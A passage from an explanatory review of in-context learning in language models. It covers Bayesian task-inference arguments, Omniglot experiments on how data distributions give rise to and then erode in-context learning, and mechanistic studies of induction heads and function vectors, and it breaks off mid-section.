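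After one correctly labelled review, sentiment has a weight of 0.499 × 0.9 = 0.4491. The weights for topic, language and reversed sentiment are 0.003, 0.002 and 0.0001. Dividing by the total of 0.4542 gives sentiment a probability of 0.989. If the label is wrong, sentiment has a weight of 0.0499 out of a total of 0.0558, so its probability is still 0.894. The table continues the calculation, and its last column shows how likely the model would be to label the next review correctly.

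| Demonstrations seen | Sentiment | Topic | Language | Reversed sentiment | Next label correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.499 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.45 |
| One correct | 0.989 | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.0002 | 0.89 |
| One wrong | 0.894 | 0.054 | 0.036 | 0.016 | 0.81 |
| Two wrong | 0.853 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.138 | 0.78 |
| Three wrong | 0.406 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.593 | 0.42 |

One wrong label improves the prediction almost as much as one correct label does, because either word, "positive" or "negative", is strong evidence that the task involves sentiment, and the prior favors sentiment over its reverse. Sixteen random labels would have a similar effect if half of them were right. They would rule out topic and language but leave sentiment 499 times as probable as its reverse. If all the labels are wrong, each one multiplies the odds of reversed sentiment over sentiment by nine,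 so three are enough to make reversed sentiment more probable. It would take six if the prior for reversed sentiment were one in a million, and no number would be enough if that prior were zero.

Xie and colleagues proved a general version of this. As the number of examples grows, the right concept becomes more probable than every wrong one, provided that the examples distinguish the concepts clearly enough to outweigh some noise. The noise arises because a prompt jumps between unrelated cases, which ordinary documents don't do. The proof assumes that the model has learned its training distribution exactly and that the task in the prompt is one of the concepts in that distribution.

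The researchers also trained small networks on artificial documents built from hidden concepts. The networks learned from examples in their prompts and did better when the examples were more numerous or longer. Removing the concepts from the training data showed that this ability largely depended on them. In some settings the networks did better with no examples than with a few. Similarly, GPT-3 scored lower on LAMBADA with one example than with none.

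It is less clear how closely language models follow Bayes' rule. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, a formula based on changing beliefs predicted the probability of a reversed answer with a correlation of 0.96 on data not used to fit it. But a Bayesian learner that assumes all the examples come from one fixed rule should not be affected by their order. When Kossen and colleagues showed models equal numbers of ordinary and reversed labels, the models leaned towards whichever rule came last. A learner that expected the rule to change partway through might do this too, so the result counts against only the simplest version of the theory.

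*AutoElicit* (2024) describes another, more technical objection to the theory that in-context learning is Bayesian. If a Bayesian learner adds examples drawn from its own predictions, those predictions should stay the same on average. Researchers found that language models' predictions change, and argued that in-context learning is therefore not Bayesian. The theory may still be a good approximation of how examples and prior knowledge combine.

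### Do examples only locate known tasks?

Part of the case for this view is that an example contains so little information. A label chosen from two options carries at most one bit, which can't specify what makes a review positive. If performance jumps after one such label, nearly everything the model uses must already be in its weights. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) proves that a model trained on a mixture of tasks can pick out one of them from a limited number of examples, and describes the process as "more about identifying the task than about learning it". The Stanford AI Lab offers further evidence from arithmetic. GPT-J did better on sums whose numbers appeared more often in its training text, which we wouldn't expect if it were applying a procedure it had just learned.

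But models also follow relations they can't have stored. The messages between two researchers are one example. The Stanford AI Lab describes another, in which GPT-3 learned almost perfectly to label sports as animals and vegetables as sports. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu et al. (2025) used patterns that require no outside knowledge and found that the models did more than repeat memorised text, but did not apply a general rule independently of the particular material.

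Defenders of the first view can reply that the models put these tasks together from familiar parts. A model that can recognize the categories "sport" and "animal" and can swap labels has all it needs for the sports-to-animals rule. This is plausible, but those who argue it accept most of the opposing view. People also learn new things by combining what they know, and few would deny that someone who worked out this rule had learned it. If "locating" covers every rule that can be built from known parts, the two views differ only over rules that cannot be built this way.

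### A stricter definition of learning

Adrian de Wynter of Microsoft and the University of York uses a definition from learning theory in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (2025). Under this definition, a system has learned a task if its error stays low on new cases, even when those cases come from a different distribution than the examples. He argues that in-context learning fits the definition mathematically, then tests how well models meet it in practice.

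The study used nine tasks, such as checking whether a string has an even number of zeros, whether one string is the reverse of another, and whether a sequence of moves leads out of a maze. The data were generated strings with as little natural language as possible. Four models, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE, received between 0 and 100 examples and made 1.89 million predictions each. The researcher gave 5% of the items a wrong label, so a model that had learned a task perfectly would score 95%.

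With the best prompt for each task, the models averaged 94% accuracy on finding a fixed pattern in a string, 61% on reversal, and 16% on computing the balance of a vending machine. Average accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 examples. Replacing the instructions with random words mattered less as examples were added, which suggests that the models were inferring the task from the examples. Accuracy fell as the test cases became less like the examples, most sharply when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a real but weak form of learning.

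The study scored any answer in the wrong format as zero, so low scores with few examples don't necessarily show that the models failed to learn the rule. On one maze task, prompts with two examples and no instructions scored 9%, and the same prompts with 100 examples scored 77%. Guessing on a yes-or-no question gives about 50%, so much of that gain must have come from getting the format right. The ordinary learning programs used for comparison, which trained on 2,000 examples, also got worse on unfamiliar cases in every task but one, so this sensitivity is not specific to prompting.

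The tasks also don't show whether the models were locating a task they already knew or learning a new one. The strings were new, but checking for an even number of zeros is a textbook exercise that a model could recognise without instructions. The study also left out reasoning models, which de Wynter expected to do better, and never tested prompts with exactly one example.

### Tasks that were absent from training

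The cleanest tests control the training data. *Scaling to Adapt* (2026) does this with a model that predicts what will happen next in a simple visual world. The researchers trained it on worlds with one unusual mechanism each, then tested it, with its weights fixed, on worlds that combined two. The model had seen each mechanism in training, but never these pairs. It predicted the next state correctly 31.6% of the time with nothing in the context and 69.3% of the time with 256 observed moves.

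The same model did much worse when the mechanism itself was new, a gate that blocks sideways movement in certain rows. Overall accuracy rose with more context, but accuracy fell on the moves the gate should have stopped, and the model often predicted movement straight through it. One would expect this if the model can recombine familiar mechanisms but has trouble learning an unfamiliar one. This is a single case in a model that does not use language, so we can't conclude from it that language models have the same limit.

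Theorists have drawn a similar distinction. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) extends the Bayesian account to tasks that have zero probability in the training data, provided they break down into steps that do occur there. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) shows why training on a fixed list of tasks can hurt performance on new ones. A model gets the best training score by treating every prompt as one of the listed tasks. In the paper's simulations, which used a simpler learner than a transformer, the system first learned the average task, then a solution that also worked on new tasks, and finally memorised the list. Whether a system locates a known task or learns a new one may therefore depend on when its training stops and how varied the training tasks are.

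The 2026 results for language models are less encouraging than the experiments with new labels. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) gave models new meanings for words through patterns in the context. Open models formed an internal representation of these meanings but struggled to use it even in simple tasks, and the strongest reasoning models tested were also unreliable. On *CL-bench* (2026), which tests knowledge supplied in long documents, the best model at the time, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks. These failures to use new information mean that following a new pairing of labels is an easy case, but they do not prove that a model only recognises old tasks.

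### What one example can settle

Most of these experiments used at least four demonstrations, and usually 16 or more. *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, a 2024 study, used only one. It gave models a pair such as "Germany" and "Berlin" and checked whether the label brought up the word "capital", as a sign that the model had recognised the task. The label did this on some datasets but not others. On film reviews, for example, the label "negative" did not clearly bring up "sentiment".

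A jump in accuracy after one label is good evidence that the model recognized a task it already knew, because one label contains too little information to teach the task. But ignoring one reversed label is not good evidence that a model can't learn the reversed rule, since it may reasonably be treating the label as a mistake. In the worked example, a perfect Bayesian learner keeps following the ordinary sentiment rule after one or two wrong labels, even though it is able to switch to the reversed rule.

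Meaningless labels don't solve the problem, because a learner told once that a glowing film review is "foo" can't know whether "foo" means positive, means about films, or applies to everything. It could label the next item correctly only through a lucky guess or prior expectations about which distinctions matter. The pairing can't be defined without at least one example of each class.

One example can teach something new when it contains the new information. A demonstration of removing symbols from a word shows the whole operation, and a definition states what an invented word means. The learner still needs a lot of prior knowledge to use either, but the link between the invented word and its meaning can't have come from training.

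## Handwritten characters and the training data that produces one-shot learning

Experiments on trained language models can show how they use an example, but not which features of the training text gave them that ability. To find out, researchers have trained small networks on data they designed themselves. Many used handwritten characters, because the world's alphabets have many distinct characters that a learner is unlikely to know.

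### Omniglot and the human score

The standard collection is Omniglot, which Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum introduced in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015). It contains 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, including Greek, Korean and some scripts invented for television. Twenty online workers drew each character, copying a printed version with a mouse or trackpad.

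In the one-shot test, a person sees one drawing of an unfamiliar character and has to find the same character among 20 from that alphabet. Forty people were wrong 4.5% of the time, compared with 95% for random guessing. *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019), a later review, treats this as an upper limit on human error because the participants answered quickly and had no incentive to be accurate.

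Lake and colleagues also wrote a program called BPL, which was wrong only 3.3% of the time. BPL represents a character as a set of instructions for drawing it. It infers which pen strokes could have produced the character in one image, then checks how well the same strokes explain each of the 20 candidates. It had learned which strokes are common, and how much they vary, from recordings of people drawing 30 other alphabets. When the researchers limited it to one stroke per character, its error rate rose to 14.0%.

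Neural networks made more errors, and they did much worse when trained on fewer alphabets. The table gives error rates in percent. The researchers tried two selections of five alphabets.

| Learner | 30 practice alphabets | Five practice alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3 | 4.3 and 4.0 |
| Simple image network | 13.5 | 24.0 and 22.3 |
| Prototypical network | 13.7 | 30.8 and 29.3 |

A prototypical network is closely related to the matching networks of Vinyals and colleagues. Matching networks scored highly on unfamiliar characters, but on an easier test, in which the 20 choices belonged to different alphabets. Their training set was also larger because it counted rotated copies of the characters as extra classes. On the easier test, the prototypical network's error rate was only 4.0%.

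Later papers disagree about whether networks have mastered Omniglot, partly because they use different tests. *OmniPrint* (Sun, Tu and Guyon, 2022) describes recent results as almost perfect. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) repeats the argument that networks had not matched people at telling apart characters from the same alphabet unless developers added many altered copies of the training images. With such copies, one network's error rate fell to 1.5%. Most people know only one or a few alphabets, so they do well with far less practice of this kind, but they also have years of experience drawing and looking at shapes.

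### Training that does not require the context

The prototypical and matching networks were trained on one-shot problems, whereas GPT-3 gained its one-shot ability from training on ordinary text. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) used Omniglot to look for properties of text that could explain this.

They trained a transformer with about 830,000 weights on sequences of eight drawings, each followed by a number as its label, and then a ninth drawing whose label the network had to predict. Each character kept the same number throughout training, so this network, unlike that of Santoro and colleagues, could succeed by storing every character's label in its weights.

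In some sequences, called "bursty", the ninth character had already appeared three times with its label, so the network could also answer by finding a match and copying its label. A second character also appeared three times, so the network couldn't simply choose the most common label. In the other sequences, the researchers drew all the characters at random.

Since both methods give the same answer in a bursty sequence, Chan and colleagues tested them separately. The context test used two characters that the network had never seen, with four labelled drawings of each, so it measured few-shot rather than one-shot learning. The researchers assigned the labels 0 and 1 at random in every sequence, so the network could not use stored labels, and guessing between the two would be right half the time. In the weights test, the characters had their usual labels, but the ninth character, which the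 network had to label, had not appeared earlier in the sequence. The network had to have learned its label in training, since guessing among 1,600 labels would almost always fail.

### Bursts, rare characters and changing labels

The network did better on the context test, and worse on the weights test, as the share of bursty sequences grew. Increasing the number of characters had the same effect, and bursty sequences were not enough without a large number of characters. With 90% of the sequences bursty, context scores rose when the number of characters increased from 100 to 1,600, and again when rotated and mirrored copies brought the total to 12,800.

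The researchers then gave each character several possible labels. For each sequence, they chose one at random and used it throughout, much as a word with several meanings usually keeps one meaning within a document. The more labels each character had, the better the network learned from context.

Variation in the drawings also helped, which surprised the researchers. They compared training on one fixed image of each character, on that image with random noise, and on drawings by 20 people. The drawings by 20 people varied the most and made the task harder, but they produced the strongest in-context learning because they interfered more with memorising than with matching.

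All these changes make a stored label harder to learn or less reliable. The network has few chances to learn a rare character's label, and a stored label is often wrong if the character's label changes. In both cases, a labelled example a few positions earlier is still useful.

Chan and colleagues note that their networks did almost as well on new characters as on familiar ones, and present this as evidence against the view that language models only draw on examples seen in training. The result is good evidence that a network can use a pairing that wasn't in its training data. However, the network was trained throughout to find a match and copy its label, so the experiment doesn't show that it could learn an unfamiliar kind of task.

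### The skewed distribution

In the experiments so far, a network learned to use either the context or its weights, but language models do both. Chan and colleagues suspected that the difference lay in how often each item appears. Their characters had all been equally common, whereas a few words make up much of any text and most words are rare. A Zipfian distribution describes this pattern:

$$p(x) \propto \frac{1}{x^{\alpha}}$$

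Here $x$ is an item's rank, with 1 for the most common, and $\alpha$ sets how skewed the distribution is. If $\alpha$ is 0, each of 12,800 characters appears equally often. If $\alpha$ is 1, the ten most common characters make up about 29% of the data, and the 10,000th most common appears about once in 100,000 draws.

With no skew, the network used the context and stored almost nothing. With a strong skew, it learned the common labels but lost the ability to use the context. At $\alpha = 3$, three characters made up 97% of the data. In between, at $\alpha = 1$, the network did well on both tests, labeling the ten most common characters from memory and new ones from the context. It did not learn the labels of the rare characters at any level of skew.

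Word frequencies in natural languages also have an exponent of about 1. The match is suggestive, but Chan and colleagues warn that the best value may depend on the training set-up. The network could also tell which example in the context matched the character it had to label, but it didn't reliably answer with that example's label. It did very well when the researchers considered only the two labels in the context, but much less well when it could give any label, because it often gave one that wasn't in the context.

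### Recurrent networks on the same data

Chan and colleagues repeated the experiment with two kinds of recurrent network. They tried 15 combinations of training settings for each kind, with 2 and with 12 layers. None of the recurrent networks did better than chance on the context test. They were also no better than the transformers on the weights test, so stronger memorising doesn't explain their failure on the context test.

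Recurrent networks can still learn in context when their training requires it, as did the network that Wang and colleagues trained to maximize reward. The comparison by Chan and colleagues shows only that when the weights alone can solve most of the training task, transformers may still learn to use the context, while the recurrent networks they tested did not.

### An ability that fades with more training

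Chan and colleagues stopped after 500,000 training steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained networks for up to 50 million steps, using only bursty sequences. Performance on the context test rose and then faded, while the training loss kept falling. The network stopped copying from the context even though copying would still have solved every training sequence.

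Making the network deeper did not prevent the decline. An 18-layer network peaked lower than a 12-layer one, and their scores declined at similar rates. The researchers also compared two training sets of 256,000 drawings each, one with 12,800 characters drawn 20 times each and the other with 1,600 characters in 160 versions each. The set with more characters led to a higher peak and a slower decline. A Zipfian skew with an exponent of 1 delayed the peak and slowed the decline, while an exponent of 2 prevented the ability from appearing.

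The most effective remedy was a penalty on large weights, a common technique called regularisation. At moderate strength it stopped the decline for as long as the researchers trained the network, but the network then learned few labels in its weights. The penalty worked when they applied it to the layers thought to store facts or to the part that processes images, but not to the attention layers alone. This suggests that stored labels were displacing the use of context.

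### Two strategies that share parts

Two years later, a similar team looked inside a smaller network, a two-layer transformer, to see what replaced the lost ability (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*). Each sequence contained exactly one labelled example of each of two characters, one of which matched the query, the drawing to be labelled. They used four tests.

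| Test | Labelled characters in the context | What the network needs |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The right character, with a new label | The pairing in the context |
| Weights | Neither the right character nor its label | A label stored in the weights |
| Mixed | The right label, next to a wrong character | A stored pairing and a label to copy |
| Flip | Two characters with their labels swapped | Either pairing, which lead to opposite answers |

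Late in training, the network scored 98.7% on the mixed test, where guessing between the two labels would score 50%, but hardly beat chance on the weights test. It used its weights to select which label in its context belonged to the query and then copied that label, rather than relying on memory alone. On the flip test, it went from following the new pairings to following the old ones. A model can therefore depend heavily on its context and still ignore the pairings in it.

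The two strategies used much of the same circuitry in the network. The induction heads in the second layer, which copy what followed an earlier match, hardly changed during the switch. The change was in the first layer, which at first linked each label to the drawing before it and later mostly passed on information about the label itself.

This sharing helps explain why in-context learning appeared at all. When the researchers reshuffled the labels in every sequence, so that only the context could help, a new network struggled to learn. It learned quickly once they gave it the second layer of a network that had finished ordinary training. Yet a network that had fully learned the mixed strategy first never went on to learn from the context. The researchers call this combination of help and rivalry "coopetition", and they reproduced it with a small mathematical model:

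$$\mathcal{L} = \left(\lVert a^*b^*c^* - abc\rVert^2 + \mu\right)\lVert d^*b^*c^* - dbc\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert ad\rVert^2$$

The letters $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are lists of numbers that training adjusts, and the stars mark their ideal values. In-context learning needs $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the mixed strategy needs $d$, $b$ and $c$, so progress on $b$ and $c$ helps both. The last term, with strength $\alpha$, penalises having $a$ and $d$ at once. In the simulation, $a$ held 20 numbers and $d$ held 160, so the model learned $a$ first. But the constant $\mu$ keeps the first bracket above zero even when $a$ is perfect, and only the mixed strategy can remove the remaining loss. As $d$ slowly improved, $a$ fell back to zero.

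If $\mu$ is zero, the faster strategy should last. Singh and colleagues tested this by making the example in the context identical to the query, instead of a different drawing of the same character. This made matching easier, and in-context learning persisted to the end of training. The change also prevented the decline in a 12-layer network. Text may have some of this advantage, since a repeated word often has exactly the same tokens.

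### Memorising a list of tasks or learning the general rule

Other research replaces characters with a list of tasks and varies the length of the list, which is called task diversity. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on three problems: drawing balls from urns, linear regression and classification. In the urn problem, each sequence consists of draws from one urn on the list, and the network predicts the next ball. A memorising network identifies which known urn the draws come from, while a generalising network estimates the mix of colours from the draws so far, which also works for a new urn.

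In all three problems, networks trained on few tasks memorised and those trained on many generalised. At intermediate diversity they generalised first and memorised later. The paper explains this as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity:

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta K^{\beta}$$

When $\eta$ is positive, the network mostly memorises. $N$ is the amount of training, $\Delta L$ is how much better memorising predicts the training data, and the last term reflects how much more complex the memorising solution is. $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are constants fitted to the networks' behaviour. Early in training, the complexity term outweighs the accuracy term, so the network mostly uses the simpler general rule. The accuracy term grows with training until the network mostly memorises. A longer list of tasks is more complex to store, and memorising it improves accuracy less,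 so the switch comes later.

With only those three constants fitted for each problem, the formula closely predicted the networks' outputs, with an $R^2$ of 0.97 for regression. The researchers modelled outputs only for sequences from the training tasks, so the fit does not directly test predictions on new tasks. They also found that the time before memorising took over grew faster than linearly with the number of training tasks. If that trend continued, a sufficiently varied training set could delay the switch indefinitely.

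Widening the layers that Singh and colleagues had linked to stored labels made these networks memorise more, but in the 2023 experiments, widening the channel that carries information between layers slowed the loss of in-context learning. Whether a larger network keeps in-context learning may therefore depend on which part is larger.

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that a much simpler system can go through the same stages. A kernel machine compares inputs using a fixed measure of similarity. Training changes how it combines these comparisons, but not which features of the input it uses. The paper gave it regression problems with a hidden rule of $d$ coefficients and $L$ worked examples. If the training tasks average out to zero, its general solution is roughly:

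$$\hat{y} \approx \frac{d}{L+d+1}\sum_{i=1}^{L} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_{\text{new}})$$

Each example's answer counts in proportion to how similar its input is to the new input, much as in a matching network. With $L$ examples of a hidden rule that has $d$ coefficients, this recovers on average a share $L/(L+d+1)$ of the rule. For a rule with three coefficients, that is 96% with 96 examples but only 20% with one.

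Memorising requires more complicated terms, which the machine learns later and which depend on irregularities in its list of tasks. With four evenly arranged tasks, a related system without feature learning generalised almost perfectly and had not memorised them after a billion training samples. When the researchers removed one kind of irregularity from a list of 256 tasks, a 12-layer transformer trained on it kept generalising throughout training. A long list of random tasks may help mainly because it is more regular than a short one. These results show that fading doesn't require two competing circuits, though such competition may still explain it in the character networks.

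The range of tasks matters as well as their number. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, studied distributions with heavy tails, in which unusual tasks are relatively common. They proved a limit on how far an ideal learner's idea of the task can be from the truth after $T$ examples. Its main term is proportional to:

$$\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{1}{\pi(\theta^*)}$$

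Here $\pi(\theta^*)$ is how probable the true task was in training. A task with probability one in a million needs twice as many examples as one with probability one in a thousand to get the same value. The worked example with reversed sentiment labels followed the same pattern.

In their regression experiments, transformers trained on heavy-tailed distributions did better on unusual tasks and worse on typical ones. The advantage disappeared with few training tasks, because a small sample covers a wide range poorly. In another experiment, on sequences in which early values strongly influenced later ones, cutting the number of tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error. Text also has long-range connections, but all of these tests used numerical data.

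### From small networks to natural text

Text has the properties that Chan and colleagues varied: words come in bursts, most are rare, and many have several meanings. *Eliciting In-Context Learning in Vision-Language Models for Videos* (2023) points out that video has these properties too. Their presence in text makes the explanation plausible for language models, but the character experiments did not test it by changing text and measuring the effect.

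The networks also learned only to label one final drawing, while a language model predicts every token of text that contains many kinds of task. The fading experiments reused the same drawings over millions of steps. If greater variety delays memorising, as the theories predict, a language model should keep its in-context learning for longer. In 2023, Singh and colleagues suggested that the large vocabulary and skewed frequencies of language might explain why nobody had yet documented fading in large language models.

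To make the data somewhat more like language, they replaced the drawings with the internal codes that LLaMa models use for tokens, sorted into 3,200 labelled groups of five. In-context learning peaked lower than it had with drawings and faded sooner. But the sequences were still lists of items and labels, without the grammar or meaning of text, so this shows only that the effect doesn't depend on images.

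Current language models still learn from context after very long training. GPT-6.1-Terra, for example, used demonstrations to find its way around an unfamiliar graph. Such models have not lost the ability completely, but they may have lost some of it, because an earlier version might have done better. Developers also tend to choose training settings using tests that include in-context learning tasks, so they may be selecting models that keep the ability.

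A more direct method is to test saved versions of a language model from different points in its training. Wang, Tang and colleagues did this and found that task recognition and task learning compete. The character networks showed a similar competition between using the context to find a familiar answer and using it to learn a new pairing. Wang, Tang and colleagues' result is evidence of competition in models trained on natural text, but it doesn't show that longer training eventually removes these models' ability to learn from an example.

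## How a single example changes the prediction inside the network

Researchers traced the character networks' use of examples to induction heads, which find an earlier match for the current input and copy what followed it. Language models also contain induction heads, as well as other heads that carry information about the task. Other researchers have used a more mathematical approach to ask whether reading an example has the same effect as a small amount of training.

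### Attention

A transformer represents each token by a vector, which is a list of numbers, and revises these vectors layer by layer. Its attention heads move information from one token to another. A head uses its trained weights to compute a query $q$ from the current token's vector, and a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ from the vector of every token $i$ so far, including the current one. It then combines the values:

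$$\text{output} = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot k_j}}$$

The product $q \cdot k_i$ scores how well token $i$ matches the query. The formula on the right, called softmax, turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. If one token out of seven scores 5 points higher than each of the others, it gets 96% of the attention, and the output is almost entirely that token's value. The network adds the output to the current token's vector, and a feed-forward network then processes each vector separately. Training fixes how a head computes its queries, keys and values, but the shares depend on the text, so a new example can change which information reaches the prediction without changing any weights.

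### An induction head at work

Suppose a model has read "the dax is red. The dax" and has to predict the next token. For simplicity, treat each word as one token. "Dax" is an invented word, so the model has not learned in training what usually follows it.

After reading "The dax is red" once, the model can continue a second "The dax" with "is red". In an early layer, a previous-token head adds information about each token to the vector of the token after it, so the vector for "is" also records that "dax" came just before. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query from the second "dax" that matches any token with "dax" just before it. The head therefore gives most of its attention to "is" and makes "is" more probable as the next token. Once "is" has joined the context, the same two heads make "red" more probable, because "red" followed the first "is".

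This works for any pair of tokens because the heads compare tokens within the context, without a stored list of pairs. But it is a very limited use of the example, because a head that matched only the latest token would also favour "red" after "The cup is".

### Evidence from small and large models

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They identified the heads by showing models a random sequence of tokens twice. During the repeat, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and makes that token more probable. They measured in-context learning by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th, rather than by using tasks with demonstrations. A model that uses context well should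 predict later tokens better.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports on 34 transformers during training. In those with more than one layer, the drop in loss from the 50th to the 500th token of the context grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. Lowering the loss by 0.4 nats makes the correct token about 1.5 times as probable. Induction heads formed in the same short period. On the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, one model became better at completing the repeated name "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

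One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning. In a single layer, the key for "is" contains no information about the token before it, so the second "dax" can't attend to "is" on the basis that it followed the first "dax". The researchers tested this explanation by changing the network so that each key could include some of the previous token's key. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and larger models developed it earlier than usual.

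The strongest evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning comes from ablation, which means disabling part of a trained network and measuring what it can no longer do. In small models with only attention heads, almost all in-context learning depended on induction heads. In small models that also had feed-forward networks, removing the induction heads reduced in-context learning too, but Olsson and colleagues were less sure that the heads accounted for most of it.

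"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports no ablations on its largest models, so the evidence there is mainly that induction heads formed and in-context learning improved at about the same time. It compares only 15 saved versions of each large model, which makes the timing less precise. The paper also notes that the models might have learned at that moment to combine information across layers, which could have produced induction heads and other mechanisms together.

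Later ablations provide causal evidence in somewhat larger models too. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tests of three models on artificial sequences. Without their induction heads, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights did no better than chance, and the one with 3 billion did much worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

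Copying from the context depends on feed-forward networks as well as attention heads. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that disabling the strongest induction head in small open models made them worse at copying, and that disabling the feed-forward network in the same layer did as much damage or more. In a model with 70 million weights, the copying score fell by 1.41 without the head and by 2.16 without the feed-forward network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of language models, concludes that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models but still depends on finding an earlier match and retrieving what followed it.

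### Function vectors

To complete "sea → mer, bread →" with "pain", a model has to recognise that the task is translating English into French and apply it to a different word. Copying can't explain this, because an induction head at the last arrow would copy "mer", which followed the first arrow.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for where a model holds this information. They began with prompts that demonstrated a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. For each attention head, they recorded the output at the last token and averaged it over many prompts for the same task. They then gave the model prompts with shuffled answers, so the demonstrations no longer showed a consistent task. While the model processed such a prompt, they replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts and measured how much more probable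 the right answer became.

In GPT-J, which has 448 attention heads, they selected the ten with the largest effect across tasks. They added up these heads' average outputs $\bar{a}_{t}$ for a given task $t$ to get its function vector:

$$v_t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}_{t}$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of selected heads. To test $v_t$, the researchers gave the model a new prompt and added $v_t$ to the vector of the prompt's last token, about a third of the way through the layers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over six tasks that included opposites, capital cities and translation into French.

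| Model | No demonstrations | With function vector | Shuffled answers | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion weights) | 5.5 | 57.5 | 39.1 | 90.8 |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7 | 57.1 | 32.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2 | 83.8 | 52.3 | 96.5 |

These scores include only questions that the model answered correctly with ten demonstrations, so they show how much of an existing ability the vector restores. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued a sentence of the form "The word 'x', means", the opposite of x appeared within five tokens in 1.5% of cases without the vector and in 55.2% with it.

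The vector worked best in the early and middle layers and had much less effect in late ones. Todd and colleagues infer that it triggers later computations rather than supplying the answer directly. It often contained information about the kind of word to output, but this information alone did not reproduce its effect, so the demonstrations had evidently supplied more than a set of possible answers.

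Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found much the same thing with a simpler method. They gave a model some demonstrations followed by a dummy question, such as "Plum →", and copied the vector the model computed for the final arrow at a middle layer. Then, in a prompt containing only the real question, they replaced the arrow's vector with the copied one. On average across 18 tasks, this kept about 80–90% of the models' accuracy with demonstrations, compared with 10–20% for the question alone.

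The researchers also inserted vectors that conflicted with the demonstrations. In one test, the demonstrations showed how to give the next letter of the alphabet, but the vector came from a task of capitalizing letters. The model gave the capital letter 77% of the time. At the point where the researchers inserted the vector, the model was apparently relying on it much more than on the demonstrations.

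Both studies used simple tasks, mostly with one-word answers, and Hendel and colleagues note that harder tasks may need more than one vector. The models had also already learned the tasks in training, so a function vector for capital cities, for example, doesn't have to contain the name of any capital. The results are therefore good evidence about task recognition, but they don't show how a model would represent a rule it hadn't encountered in training.

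### Which heads matter more

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, ranked every attention head in each of 12 models, which had between 70 million and 7 billion weights. They ranked the heads once by how strongly they behaved like induction heads and once by how much they contributed to function vectors. The top 2% of heads on the two rankings had no overlap in seven models and 5–15% overlap in the other five. However, heads that ranked high on one measure also tended to score well on the other.

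The researchers disabled growing numbers of top-ranked heads and tested the models on 19 tasks, each with ten demonstrations. Disabling function-vector heads did more damage than disabling induction heads, especially in larger models. Disabling induction heads seemed to matter too, but much of that effect came from heads that played both roles. When the researchers left the top function-vector heads in place, disabling induction heads in models with more than a billion weights did about as little harm as disabling heads at random.

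This appears to contradict an experiment by Crosbie and Shutova, cited in *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026), in which removing the top induction heads clearly lowered scores on language and pattern tasks. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that such experiments accidentally removed some function-vector heads. They disagree with Olsson and colleagues mostly about what to measure. When Yin and Steinhardt used the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million weights, though the gap narrowed as models grew. Induction heads may therefore be important for predicting repeated text but much less important for following demonstrations of a task.

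In Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, and the researchers found none that had changed in the opposite direction. They suggest that copying is an easier skill that helps a network learn the more abstract one. The time before induction heads appear also depends on the training data. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that in a simplified two-layer network, this time grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the training needed.

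### How the contributions of several examples add up

All these function-vector experiments used several demonstrations, and Todd and colleagues averaged over many prompts as well. A study from May 2026 separates the contribution of each example. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, took prompts with three, five or ten demonstrations and blocked the last token's attention to all but one of them. The function-vector heads then produced a vector based on that example, $v_i$. The researchers compared a weighted sum of these vectors with the function vector for the whole prompt:

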